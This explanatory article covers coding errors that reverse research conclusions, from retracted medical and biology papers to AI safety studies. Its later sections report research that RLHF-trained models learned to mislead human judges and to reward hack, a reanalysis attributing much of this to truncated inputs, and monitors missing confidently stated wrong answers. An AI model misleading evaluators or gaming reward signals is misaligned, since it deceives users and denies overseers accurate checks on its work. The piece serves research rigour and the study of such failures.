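# Interpretation bugs in research code that reverse safety conclusions

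## What an interpretation bug is

An interpretation bug is an error in code or data handling that produces a plausible number that doesn't mean what the researchers say it means. The program still runs to the end. Such a bug can make a harmful treatment look helpful in a medical trial. In artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, it can make a system that gives dangerous answers look like one that refuses.

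Programmers often sort bugs by symptom. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) separates crash bugs, where a program halts, hangs or raises an error, from silent bugs, where it carries on and gives a wrong result. The team found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, and 74% of them had been there for more than three years. A tester can search for crashes without knowing what the program is for, but has to know the right output to recognize a wrong one. For eight of the nine types of silent bug the team lists, no fully general test exists.

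*scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) uses "methodology bug" to mean a mistake in scientific code that gives plausible but incorrect results. For instance, one published audio program lets the user set a random seed, the number that is supposed to make a run repeatable, but never uses it. Interpretation bugs belong to this wider family of silent errors, which produce no crash, warning or obviously absurd output. They differ from other silent errors in that the arithmetic may be correct and the mistake is in what the number is taken to represent.

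### From record to abstract

A data value is "by itself meaningless", according to the US Food and Drug Administration's (2025) technical guide for companies that submit study data. The number 44 could mean anything until someone labels it as hematocrit (the share of blood volume made up of red cells) and adds a percent sign. In the guide's other example, a patient's blood pressure is listed as 90 lying down and then 110 standing. Read in order, the list shows a rise of 20 on standing up, but once arrows link the values that belong together, it shows a drop of 20.

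Data pass through several forms before they reach a reader, and FDA reviewers consider tracing them back one of the most problematic parts of any data conversion. To show why, this section follows one treated patient who has a serious bleed in an invented trial of 100 treated and 100 untreated patients.

A nurse records the bleed on a form. Information can already be lost at this step, because if the nurse leaves the box blank, nobody can later tell whether the patient had no bleed or was never asked.

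Then a clerk turns the form into codes. Arm 1 is the treatment and arm 2 is usual care. Bleeding is coded 1 for yes, 2 for no and 9 for unknown. A separate codebook lists what each code means, and an analyst who uses the wrong codebook can misread every patient's record in the file.

Next the analyst builds the variables for the analysis. Statistical software works most easily with 0 and 1, so the analyst does some recoding, which means converting a variable from one set of codes to another. The analyst wants a column called "treated" with a 1 for everyone who got the treatment. Subtracting 1 from the arm number is quick and gives a column of zeros and ones, but now the treatment is 0 and usual care is 1. The heading still reads "treated". (A conversion from 1 and 2 to 0 and 1 went wrong in just this direction in a real hospital trial, whose retraction notice FlowingData's *Study retracted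 after finding a mistaken recoding of the data* (2019) quotes.)

The software then subtracts the rate of bleeding among the zeros from the rate among the ones and returns a positive or negative estimate. Finally, an author who is several steps removed from the nurse's form looks at the sign and picks a verb for the abstract, "reduced" or "increased".

An AI study follows a similar path. The raw record is a transcript of what a model wrote. A grader, which is a program or another model, reads the transcript and assigns it a score or category, doing the jobs of both the nurse and the clerk. The researchers average the grader's verdicts into a rate, say 3% of harmful requests answered, and use it to write a sentence about how safe the model is.

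### A label swap, worked through

A label swap exchanges two categories, such as treatment and control, somewhere between data collection and analysis. Suppose that in the invented trial 20 of the 100 treated patients suffer harm, compared with 35 of the 100 untreated patients. The difference is 15 percentage points. To judge whether chance could explain it, a statistician divides it by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two groups this big. Overall, 55 of the 200 patients suffer harm, or 0.275, so the standard error is √(0.275 × 0.725 × (1/100 + 1/100)), or about 0.063. The ratio, called z, is 0.15 / 0.063, or about 2.4. This gives a p-value of about 0.02, which means that if the treatment did nothing, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about one time in fifty.

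Now swap the group codes and run everything again.

| | Correct codes | Swapped codes |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in the group labelled "treated" | 20 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| Harm in the group labelled "untreated" | 35 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Difference (treated minus untreated) | −15 points | +15 points |
| Size of z | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| p-value | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Ratio of the two risks | 0.57 | 1.75 |
| Conclusion | The treatment prevents harm | The treatment causes harm |

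The p-value counts gaps in both directions, so it stays the same when the two groups are swapped. The sample size and the width of the margin of error don't change either. Checking whether the result is "significant" therefore won't reveal the swap. The same mistake can also make a treatment that harms 35 people in 100 appear to protect them.

Interpretation bugs can also reverse conclusions about classifiers. A classifier here gives each item a score, such as how likely an AI system's answer is to be harmful. Researchers often summarise its quality with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of harmful answers the classifier catches against the share of harmless ones it flags by mistake, as the cut-off score changes. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless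 one, with ties counting as half. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

With 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers, there are 10,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless answer. If the harmful answer scores higher in 8,500 of them, the AUROC is 0.85. Swapping the labels turns those 8,500 pairs into failures, which leaves 1,500 successes and an AUROC of 0.15. In general, a value A becomes 1 − A. Flipping the sign of the score has the same effect. Making both mistakes restores the AUROC to 0.85, so the value looks correct even though the code has two bugs.

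A careful reader is more likely to catch this swap than the one in the trial, where nothing looks wrong because a treatment can plausibly cause harm. An AUROC of 0.15 is far worse than guessing, and a classifier can only be that consistently wrong if it has picked up real information and someone has read it backwards. The same is true of a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. The swap is harder to spot with a weak classifier, because 0.55 becomes 0.45 and both look like noise.

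A research group retracted five papers on the structures of two proteins, MsbA and EmrE, because an in-house program had swapped two paired measurements, which reversed the sign of the difference between them. In *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (2009), Philip Jeffrey, a structural biologist at Princeton, took good data from two other proteins, reversed the sign on purpose, and ran both versions through standard software. The quality statistics were essentially identical, because the sizes of the differences had not changed, but the resulting maps of the molecule were mirror images of each other. With sharp data, a biologist would easily notice the error, because the building blocks would have the wrong handedness. At the coarse resolution of the first MsbA study, the handedness is very hard to see.

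### Kinds of interpretation bug

A reversed scale is similar to a label swap, except that a whole range of values is reversed. *Corrigendum to "The nature of the relationship between personality traits and political attitudes"* (Verhulst, Hatemi and Martin, 2016) explains that the codebook was the exact opposite of the coding in the raw data, so people high in a trait who had been described as more conservative were actually more liberal. According to Retraction Watch, a site that follows corrections and retractions, the error had spread to four papers by the time a doctoral student, Steven Ludeke, noticed that the results contradicted the rest of the literature. This mistake is easy to make in AI research because its scales have no natural direction. A high score means a good answer if it comes from a reward model, which is trained to score outputs so that another model can learn to raise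 the score, but a bad answer if it comes from a harm classifier. Similarly, whether a high refusal rate is good depends on whether the requests are dangerous or innocent.

Columns are exchanged when two quantities are recorded in each other's place. People who deposit a helical structure in the Electron Microscopy Data Bank, a public archive, enter its twist (the angle from one unit to the next) and its rise (the distance between them). *Validation of helical symmetry parameters in EMDB* describes multiple entries in which depositors apparently swapped the two, probably through typing errors. The most common mistake in the entries checked, though, was a wrong sign on the twist.

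Sign conventions cause trouble when two people, or a person and a program, define plus and minus differently. In particle physics, Hayakawa and Kinoshita rechecked their prediction for the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, after Knecht and Nyffeler's *Hadronic light-by-light corrections to the muon g-2* reported a term of comparable size with the opposite sign. *Comment on the sign of the pseudoscalar pole contribution* traces the error to Hayakawa and Kinoshita's algebra program, which used its own definition of one mathematical object regardless of the problem's geometry. The program returned +24 for a quantity that should equal −24. Correcting for this changed their term from −55.60 to +55.60 (in units of 10⁻¹¹). An older calculation that Kinoshita published in 1985 had the right sign only because its two sign errors cancelled.

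When an analysis treats a missing value as an event, it counts events that never happened. In 2015 Amelia Karraker and Kenzie Latham published a study of older couples and reported that illness in the wife, but not in the husband, raised the risk of divorce. Karraker later explained that the analysis had coded people as divorced when they had in fact left the study (HuffPost, 2015). In the corrected version, the share of marriages ending in divorce fell from 32% to 6%, and the share lost to follow-up rose from under 1% to 35% (Retraction Watch, *Divorce study felled by a coding error gets a second chance*, 2015). It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a blank as "nothing happened".

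The remaining two kinds occur mostly in code that processes text. The first is truncated input, where part of the record never reaches the analysis. If a model opens with a paragraph of warnings and then gives the dangerous instructions anyway, a pipeline that passes only the first 200 words to the grader will record the answer as a refusal. The grader correctly scored the text it received, but the resulting refusal rate covers only the opening paragraphs.

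A grader can also misread outputs it receives in full. It may search for the phrase "I can't" and find it in "I can't stress enough how hot this gets". Or it may answer "Is this response safe?" with a yes, while the code that collects the answers treats yes as "harmful". Code that records every unreadable verdict as "safe" is another example, and it also gives a missing value a meaning that nobody intended.

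### Reversed, gone, or a different size

Bugs of the same kind can do different amounts of damage. Fixing a bug may reverse the direction of the finding (a reversed conclusion), make the finding disappear, or change only its size.

The invented trial can show all of them. Swapped codes reverse its result. If the codes are right but 13 of the 35 untreated patients marked as harmed were blanks, and those patients were fine, the real comparison is 20 against 22. Then z drops to about 0.3, and the trial no longer gives evidence of an effect. If only two of the 35 were blanks, the comparison is 20 against 33, and the treatment still looks protective, by 13 points rather than 15, with a p-value of about 0.04.

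Real cases are messier, partly because a paper usually contains more than one claim. In the divorce study, the overall difference between husbands and wives disappeared after the correction, but a difference remained for heart problems. Hayakawa and Kinoshita's term reversed, but it was one of many, and correcting it only reduced the gap between theory and measurement from 2.6 standard deviations to 1.6. Verhulst and colleagues argue that their main conclusion stands because they wanted to know how far genes explain the link between personality and politics, and the sign of the link doesn't affect that calculation. They seem to be right about the calculation. Ludeke accepts this but still thinks the errors matter a good deal, because the reversed correlations were among the largest in the field and other researchers cited them heavily.

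In one AI example of a vanishing result, a toy network seemed to perform better than its size should allow. A paper that the research group FAR.AI lists in *All Publications* traces the apparent gain to accidentally mixed labels.

### Safety conclusions

In medicine, a safety conclusion is a claim that a treatment's harms are rare enough, or no more common than the alternative's, for a given group of patients at a given dose. In AI, it is usually a claim that a system does some harmful thing at most a stated share of the time under the test conditions. It can also be a claim that a safeguard works, such as a filter that lowers the rate of harmful answers or a monitor that catches them.

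Most safety conclusions are claims that something does not happen, or happens rarely, so bugs that lose events tend to make a system look safer than it is. If a company's software drops half the recoveries in a drug trial, the drug looks disappointing and somebody will probably investigate. If a grader drops half the harmful answers, the model looks safer, which gives people less reason to check. Errors less dramatic than a complete reversal also matter. Reporting a true rate of 20% as 1% does not change the direction of the conclusion, but it can change the decision to release a system.

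### Fraud and disputed choices

An interpretation bug is an accident. US rules for federally funded health research define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and they exclude "honest error or differences of opinion". The Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025) tells universities how to distinguish misconduct from honest error when someone under investigation claims to have made a mistake. Investigators should ask, among other things, whether the mistake is scientifically plausible, whether it is a single occurrence or part of a pattern, whether most of the errors favour the hypothesis, and whether the researcher took reasonable steps to correct the data. For a single swapped column in code that anyone can inspect, most of the answers would suggest honest error. The result alone is not enough to decide, because falsification and carelessness can produce the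 same table.

Disagreements about method are a separate category. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), in *Corrections and Version Control*, holds that matters of debate are not errors and belong in letters or new papers. Its rules for errors roughly follow the division above. A coding problem that doesn't change the direction or implications of the results calls for a correction. If an honest error significantly changes the conclusions, the paper may need to be retracted and, if the underlying science is sound, replaced with a corrected version.

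The same operation can be a choice in one study and a bug in another. Researchers who test ways to quit smoking often count everyone who drops out as still smoking. They do this on purpose and say so, and a critic can argue that it is too harsh. Karraker and Latham counted dropouts as divorced without knowing it, and they did not defend this once they saw the error.

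## Case reports from the sciences

In November 2018, researchers at Johns Hopkins reported that a support programme helped keep people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) from returning to hospital. Eleven months later they retracted the paper because an analyst had swapped the two groups. They published a corrected version, which showed that patients in the programme had needed hospital care about twice as often as the others.

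### Swapped groups in a hospital trial

The trial enrolled 240 hospital patients in Baltimore. Of these, 120 were randomly assigned to a three-month programme in which specially trained nurses taught patients and their family caregivers to manage COPD. The other 120 got usual care, which included 30 days of support after discharge. A press release, Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study: Self-Management Program for Patients with COPD Boosts Quality of Life* (2018), announced that patients in the programme went back to hospital at half the rate of the others and reported a better quality of life. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for practising doctors, reported these results and later told its readers that the corrected analysis showed harm.

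The analyst had changed the patients' group codes from 1 and 2 to 0 and 1, but had assigned the new codes the wrong way round. With the codes corrected, Aboumatar, Naqibuddin and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of a Hospital-Initiated Program Combining Transitional Care*, report an average of 1.40 COPD-related hospital stays and emergency visits per patient over six months with the programme, against 0.72 with usual care. The difference is 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.15, p = 0.004). The programme group also had more hospital stays, 202 against 137. Deaths were nearly equal, with 8 in the programme group and 7 in the usual-care group.

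An analyst could test the new column and find nothing wrong. Counting the codes would have exposed the swap if the groups had differed in size, but each had 120 people. Comparing the groups at the start of the trial doesn't help either, because randomization is meant to make them similar. On the quality-of-life questionnaire, for instance, the programme group started at 62.3 and the usual-care group at 63.6. Tabulating the old codes against the new ones is a better test, but it only works if the analyst knows which treatment the old 1 stood for. A check has to connect the code to something outside the data file, such as the randomization list or a nurse's record of who attended the sessions.

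Unlike the result for hospital visits, the quality-of-life result did not simply reverse in the corrected version. The first version reported an improvement on a questionnaire that runs from 0 (best) to 100 (worst), where a change of 4 points matters to patients. Correcting the swap alone should have produced a deterioration of the same size with the same p-value. Instead, scores worsened by 2.81 points with the programme and improved by 2.69 points with usual care, for an adjusted difference of 5.18 points (confidence interval −2.15 to 12.51, p = 0.11). So the programme did not improve quality of life, but the trial can't show that it made it worse.

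If every step of an analysis uses the swapped codes and treats the two groups alike, correcting the codes exactly reverses every comparison. An inexact reversal means that some step used the correct codes, treated the groups differently, or changed between the two versions. The handling of missing scores is a likely cause, because 37 of the 240 patients didn't complete the study and somebody had to decide what to do about their questionnaires. Whatever the cause, exchanging the column headings in the paper's tables would not have corrected the results, so the team had to run the analysis again.

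The programme had a sensible rationale, which may have made the first result easy to believe. In an interview with the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which funded the trial, the researchers said that patients who can recognise early signs of trouble feel less anxious and need fewer readmissions. They added that the hospital was so pleased with the programme that it was still offering it more than a year after the research ended. But the opposite result is about as easy to explain, because someone who has learned to look for early signs may go to the emergency department sooner and more often. That explanation is only a guess, and Aboumatar and colleagues call the harm unanticipated and ask for more research into the reasons.

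A swap can involve only some of a trial's participants. Retraction Watch's *Paper claiming vaping tops nicotine gum for smoking cessation retracted from JAMA* (2024) describes a Chinese trial that found vaping no worse than a prescription drug for quitting smoking, and better than nicotine gum. In the data, 109 participants in one arm were swapped with 109 in another. The researchers alerted the journal to "significant coding errors" and other problems, and it retracted the paper two months after publication.

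A partial swap makes two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose a trial has two arms of 400 people each, and a bug swaps 109 people from each arm into the other. Each arm then contains 291 of its own people and 109 of the other's, so the measured difference is (291 − 109)/400 of the true difference, or about 46%. The sign reverses only if more than half of each arm is swapped. The error matters most in trials that aim to show one treatment is no worse than another, because a smaller difference favors that conclusion.

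### The right digits with the wrong labels

In March 2017 Catherine Gunzenhauser and Antje von Suchodoletz published a study of self-regulation, roughly the ability to stay on task and control one's behaviour, among children in German elementary schools. Earlier research had mostly found girls ahead, but the two researchers found boys ahead and included "Boys have caught up" in their title. They suggested that the boys' disadvantage in earlier studies might be specific to the children and places sampled.

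The republished version is titled "Boys have not caught up". As Gunzenhauser explained in Retraction Watch's *Boys will be boys* (2017), the paper questionnaires used 0 and 1 for boy and girl, but the labels in SPSS, the statistics program that held the data, reversed the two codes. Somebody double-checked the coding during data entry and missed the error.

This mistake is hard to catch because the digits themselves were right. A common safeguard is to have two clerks type in the same forms and compare the results, but both would have typed 0 wherever the form had a 0, and the two files would have matched. The Baltimore trial's original codes were still on the computer, so another analyst could have rerun the conversion and found the fault. In the German study, anyone who started from the data file would have reproduced the wrong answer, however carefully they wrote their code.

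Gunzenhauser found the error when she and her colleagues used the same data for a different question. On a variable they hadn't examined in the first paper, they found a sex difference in the opposite direction from a large body of research. She found no fault in the electronic file, so she went back to the paper questionnaires. The error was probably easier to notice because a swapped sex variable reverses every sex difference in the file. The first unexpected result could have reflected a real difference in these boys, but a second in the same direction made a fault in the data more likely.

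The journal gave the revised paper the same level of review as the first one. The managing editor saw no reason for more scrutiny, since the mistake seemed entirely unintended. That is fair to the authors but less reassuring about review, because a reviewer who sees only the manuscript cannot check it against the questionnaires.

### A reversed political scale

In 2012 Brad Verhulst, Lindon Eaves and Peter Hatemi published a paper in the *American Journal of Political Science* on whether personality shapes people's politics or the same genes influence both. They reported that people high in psychoticism are more conservative, and that people high in neuroticism, and people who tend to present themselves in a flattering light, are more liberal. Psychoticism is the psychologist Hans Eysenck's name for a tough-minded, impulsive and unconventional streak, and has little to do with psychosis.

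All of these directions were backwards. The authors had read high scores on the political questions as conservative when they were liberal. Their 2016 erratum reverses the descriptions, so that high psychoticism goes with liberal views and the other two traits with conservative ones. The same mistake appears throughout the 2010 paper by Verhulst, Hatemi and Nicholas Martin.

The calculation behind the genetic conclusion helps in judging the authors' defence that the error does not affect it. Twin studies compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest version, a researcher correlates one twin's personality score with the other twin's political score. If this correlation is 0.20 for identical twins and 0.12 for fraternal twins, doubling the gap gives the part due to shared genes, 2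 × (0.20 − 0.12) = 0.16. If the correlation between personality and politics within the same person is 0.24, genes account for 0.16/0.24, or two thirds, of the link.

Reversing the political scale changes the three correlations to −0.20, −0.12 and −0.24, and the genetic part to −0.16. The genetic share of the link is still two thirds (−0.16 divided by −0.24), so a reader who only wants to know that share gets the right answer even if the scale is backwards.

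Other readers wanted to know what kind of person holds which views, and they got the opposite of what the data showed. Ludeke, the doctoral student who spotted the error, objected to this reversal. The 2010 paper linked an unconventional streak to conservative politics, which should have looked odd to anyone in the field, but it stood for six years. Nobody could have caught the mistake by checking the statistics, because the correlations were the right size and the genetic model fitted just as well. To catch it, someone had to know which way the relationship usually goes and ask why this one was different.

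### Dropouts counted as divorces

Karraker and Latham's study of illness and divorce used data from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, and counted people who left the survey as divorced. This error changed what the outcome measured rather than exchanging two groups.

The correction cut the share of marriages ending in divorce from 32% to 6%. About four in five of the supposed divorces weren't divorces, so the "divorce" variable mostly measured whether people had stopped answering the survey, which illness can easily affect. Suppose that in 100 marriages where the wife stays healthy, 6 couples divorce and 20 leave the survey, while in 100 marriages where she falls ill, 6 divorce and 30 leave. The bug would count these as 26 and 36 divorces, and illness would seem to raise the risk of divorce by more than a third. With the right codes, both groups have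 6 divorces. The apparent increase in this example doesn't depend on any husband abandoning a sick wife, although many people understood the finding that way.

In this case the wrong numbers did contain a clue. Fewer than 1% of the marriages were reported as lost to follow-up, which is implausibly low for a survey that tracks older people over many years. Someone checking the table of outcomes could have asked where the dropouts had been counted, even without looking at the illness results.

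A group at Bowling Green State University in Ohio noticed the problem when they tried to reproduce the divorce rate from the survey and got a very different estimate. They asked the authors why, and Karraker sent them the file of commands that had produced the analysis. The group found the faulty step in it. With only the published paper, they could have shown that the two estimates disagreed, but not which one was wrong. The journal retracted the article about four months after publication and later printed a corrected version.

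### Mirror-image proteins and an inverted map

Geoffrey Chang's laboratory at the Scripps Research Institute in California studied proteins that pump drugs and other substances out of cells, which helps bacteria resist antibiotics and tumours resist chemotherapy. In September 2001 his group published the first structure of one of these pumps, MsbA, in *Science*. By the end of 2005 it had published four more papers on MsbA and another pump, EmrE.

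To find such a structure, a researcher shines X-rays through a crystal of the protein and measures the bright spots they make on a detector. The spots come in pairs, and heavy atoms in the crystal make one spot of a pair slightly brighter than the other. These differences help determine the molecule's shape, including whether it is left-handed or right-handed. Conventional software keeps track of which spot is which. Chang's group used its own program, which swapped the two columns of measurements, so the protein came out as a mirror image, with other parts of the structure also wrong. Chang traced the errors to about ten lines of the program, according to Gawrylewski's *Retractions unsettle structural bio* in *The Scientist*.

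Chang used the 2001 structure and the same software to help with the four studies that followed, so the later papers' apparent support for the first was not independent. Five agreeing studies would be strong evidence if each had a separate small chance of going wrong, but here one fault was enough to make all five wrong in a consistent way.

Some biologists doubted Chang's structure from the beginning because biochemical experiments on similar proteins suggested a different arrangement. Christopher Higgins, who studied the same family of pumps in London, told Gawrylewski that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". They had no other structure of a complete pump to compare it with until September 2006, when Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher published a sharper structure of a related protein that didn't fit Chang's. *Retraction* (Chang, Roth and colleagues, 2006) withdrew the three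 *Science* papers that December, and retractions of the other two followed. By then the five papers had 729 citations.

Chang said that he had trusted the program's output as he would a social security number, but that he now checks it constantly. Such mistakes mostly harm other people. *Errors in structural biology are not the exception* points out that the risk to any one laboratory head is fairly low, while mistakes in published structures waste the time and money of those who rely on them. For example, a chemist might spend months designing a drug to fit an incorrectly modelled pocket.

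A similar error in 2013 lasted only weeks. Liang Shi and colleagues published a map of a potassium channel, a protein that lets potassium through a cell's membrane, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They had imaged flat crystals of the protein with an electron microscope, but the contrast of their final map was inverted. In a notice reprinted by Retraction Watch, they explain that they had interpreted the background as protein.

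The notice lists another mistake. The authors had taken the crystal's repeating square to be 175 ångströms on each side when it was 124 (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The ratio of those lengths is about 1.41, the square root of 2, which is the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side. The analysis had apparently found a real regularity in the crystal but used a square with twice the correct area.

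Four researchers identified the errors, among them Roderick MacKinnon, who shared the 2003 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on channels of this kind. The authors thanked them in the notice and retracted the paper within six weeks. Expertise seems a more important difference between the two cases than a faster culture of correction. By 2013 MacKinnon and others knew well what a potassium channel looks like. In 2001 nobody had seen a complete pump of MsbA's type, so the people who doubted Chang's structure had no equally detailed one to challenge it with.

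### How people noticed

| Study | Time from publication to correction or retraction | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| COPD programme | 11 months | The authors found the programming error themselves |
| Boys' self-regulation | About 7 months | The first author got a strange result in a second analysis |
| Personality and politics (2012 paper) | About 4 years | A doctoral student saw a conflict with other research |
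| Illness and divorce | About 4 months | Another group couldn't reproduce the divorce rate |
| MsbA | 5 years and 3 months | Another laboratory published a conflicting structure |
| Potassium channel | Under 6 weeks | Specialists recognised that the map was wrong |

Researchers found several of these errors while doing other work. Gunzenhauser was using her data to study a different question, and the vaping researchers were planning a secondary analysis of their trial. Jae Kang, a researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, had reported a link between cholesterol-lowering statins and a lower risk of the eye disease glaucoma. Retraction Watch's *“Statins May Cut Glaucoma Risk,” said a New York Times headline* (2020) recounts that she found a coding error in that study while reviewing the results of another, and that the journal retracted and replaced the paper. Researchers who use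 a dataset only once don't get this later chance to notice an error.

Outsiders usually needed a competing result or access to the original analysis to find the error. Other people also found errors in the muon calculation and the Duke University gene signatures for choosing chemotherapy by redoing the work. How much a critic can establish depends a lot on what the original team shares. The Bowling Green researchers had the commands and could identify the fault, whereas Higgins had only the published structure and could do little more than disbelieve it.

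All of these papers had passed peer review, but we can infer little from that about how often reviewers catch such bugs, because errors caught in review are removed before publication and never become cases. Measuring the catch rate would also require data on those errors.

For the same reason, nobody can work out from these cases how common interpretation bugs are. A bug becomes a known case only if somebody notices it and makes it public. Ten known cases could be a tenth of 100 mistakes or a hundredth of 1,000, and the first would be far less worrying. The known cases also aren't a random sample, because most of them concern results that were surprising, much cited or in the news, which readers are more likely to check.

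Whether people disclose errors also depends on their circumstances. In *The tale of a transposition error*, a 2026 essay, a researcher describes finding a mistake of their own and deciding not to "unsee" it. The researcher thinks the correction did not change the study's meaning, but still felt fear and guilt over the decision. They say it would be much harder for someone on an insecure contract or in a brutal research culture. If that is right, the public cases come disproportionately from people whose circumstances made reporting easier.

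*Opening the black box of article retractions* looked at researchers whose papers were retracted because of data-management errors. They found the process highly stressful, and three quarters said they had changed how they worked afterwards. This is decent evidence that researchers take a retraction seriously, but it doesn't show that their new habits work, since the study relies on their own reports and can't include people who never found out about their mistakes.

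Counting retractions wouldn't show how often errors reverse a paper's conclusions, because journals retract papers for very different errors. *Retraction and republication* (Cagney, Horton and colleagues, 2016) discusses a study of hospital care that was retracted and replaced after a miscalculation had affected almost every number in it. One correction changed the share of patients who got aspirin within a day of admission from 79.3% to 79.7%, and four reviewers agreed that the study's conclusions stood. The COPD trial was also retracted and replaced, but the paper on personality and politics got an erratum for its reversed political scale, so a count of retractions would miss it.

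## Case reports from AI safety research

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that a common way of training AI models on human feedback teaches them to mislead people. Another group later reviewed the code and found that the model was answering questions about stories it had mostly never seen.

### Stories cut short

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, researchers train a reward model to predict the ratings, and they then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. People sometimes mistake a persuasive answer for a correct one. The reward model can learn to make the same mistake, and the trained model can learn to exploit it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model's score goes up but its work doesn't improve.

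Other researchers had already made models that mislead on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether the same behaviour appears by accident in ordinary training, and their paper attracted interest mainly because they reported that it does.

The researchers used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Llama 2 7B, a small language model, had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, showed them the passage, the question and the model's argument, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right.

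After the model was trained with a general-purpose reward model, readers approved 9.4 percentage points more of its answers, but the answers were barely more accurate. The share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. With a reward model built for this task, that share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In a separate programming test, ten students judged whether the model's code worked, and the share of faulty programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

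In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) explain that they had meant to build on this work. They reran the training on QuALITY with the general-purpose reward model and got similar results, but then noticed that the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even before RLHF, the model chose B for 88.5% of the questions. The original researchers hadn't known about this.

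The cause seemed to be a few lines of code that set the maximum input length. The code cut the stories off at 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. Llama 2 accepts up to 4,096 tokens, so the team had to cut some text, but not nearly this much. To measure the effect, Chandna and colleagues gave the full and shortened stories to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked whether the short version still contained enough to answer the question. GPT-4o's answer was no for 86–88% of the examples. It can be wrong about this, but it answered 92–95% of the questions correctly when given the full story, and even a fairly high error rate would leave most of the questions unanswerable from the shortened text.

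The reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it.

Wen and colleagues attributed the gap between approval and correctness to ordinary RLHF. But on QuALITY, their code measured what happens when a model that usually can't find the answer learns to please a judge that can't look it up. This is an interpretation bug even though no label or sign was swapped, because the number did not measure what they said it did.

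Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the whole story available to both the model and the reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%, which is chance with two options. Part of the improvement may come from the model finishing more of its answers. The training curves start at only 36%, and early in training the model sometimes ran out of space before answering. But a model that always finished its answer and still guessed would get 50%, so this can't explain the full rise to 72%.

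The original authors defended the design. Wen told Chandna's team that the reward model wasn't given the story because the human judges in an earlier study hadn't been given the whole story either. The authors also described truncation and limited information as part of a realistic setup for human evaluation.

This is a fair point about judges, who often know less than the system they are judging. But the earlier judges had other aids for checking an argument, and Wen and colleagues did not mention the restriction in their paper. Unlike the reward model, their human readers could see the passage. The defence also doesn't explain why the model in training should see so little of the story, since a company that wants a model to answer questions about documents will normally let it read them.

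The reanalysis covers only one setting, QuALITY with the general-purpose reward model, because each run needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days and the team couldn't afford to test the others. The team also didn't repeat the study with human readers, so nobody knows whether people would find the repaired model's wrong answers more or less convincing. The reanalysis therefore reversed the finding about accuracy, but it removed much of the support for the finding about misleading people without refuting it.

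In one control run, Chandna and colleagues kept Llama 3.1 and the added reasoning, but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full stories must account for most of the improvement. However, the reward hacking, which they define as reward going up while accuracy goes down, did not return. Something else they changed must also have mattered, unless the original drop from 52% to 50% was mostly noise. In their summary, they attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information, which is a stronger claim than this run supports.

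The programming result is more credible. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to check. But most descriptions were complete, and the reward came from running the program on two simple tests. Nobody has yet shown that removing these limits changes the result.

Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human approval clearly can teach models to mislead people, and they think this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings. But they argue that this experiment provides little evidence about how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

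### How a grader can reverse a ranking

In the QuALITY experiment, both the reward model and the human readers acted as graders. A grader that makes mistakes can rank the worse of two models first. Suppose model A answers 60% of questions correctly and model B answers 50%, and readers accept 90% of the correct answers from either one. Suppose they also accept 41% of A's wrong answers and 65% of B's, which are about the rates Wen and colleagues found before and after training with the task-specific reward model. Readers would then approve about 70% of A's answers (0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.41) and about 78% of B's (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.65), so B would look better although it is wrong more often.

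A careless grader reverses the order of two models only if it treats them differently or accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, as it would after a label swap. If a model is correct a share c of the time, and the grader accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, the approval rate is f + (t − f)c. When t and f are the same for both models and t is larger than f, the more accurate model always gets the higher approval rate. The gap between the models only shrinks, to 49% of its true size when t is 0.90 and f is 0.41.

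A grader may treat models differently simply because one sounds more certain. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether its training monitors would detect various kinds of reward hacking. The monitors caught about 90% of the examples but did not reliably catch cases where a model states a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepts it.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes training GPT-2, an early language model, to summarize articles, using hired raters who picked the best of four summaries. The raters strongly preferred the trained model's summaries to ones that people had written. They even preferred the article's first three sentences to the human-written summaries. When the researchers read the summaries themselves, they preferred the human-written ones, which were accurate and gave a better idea of the article's overall message.

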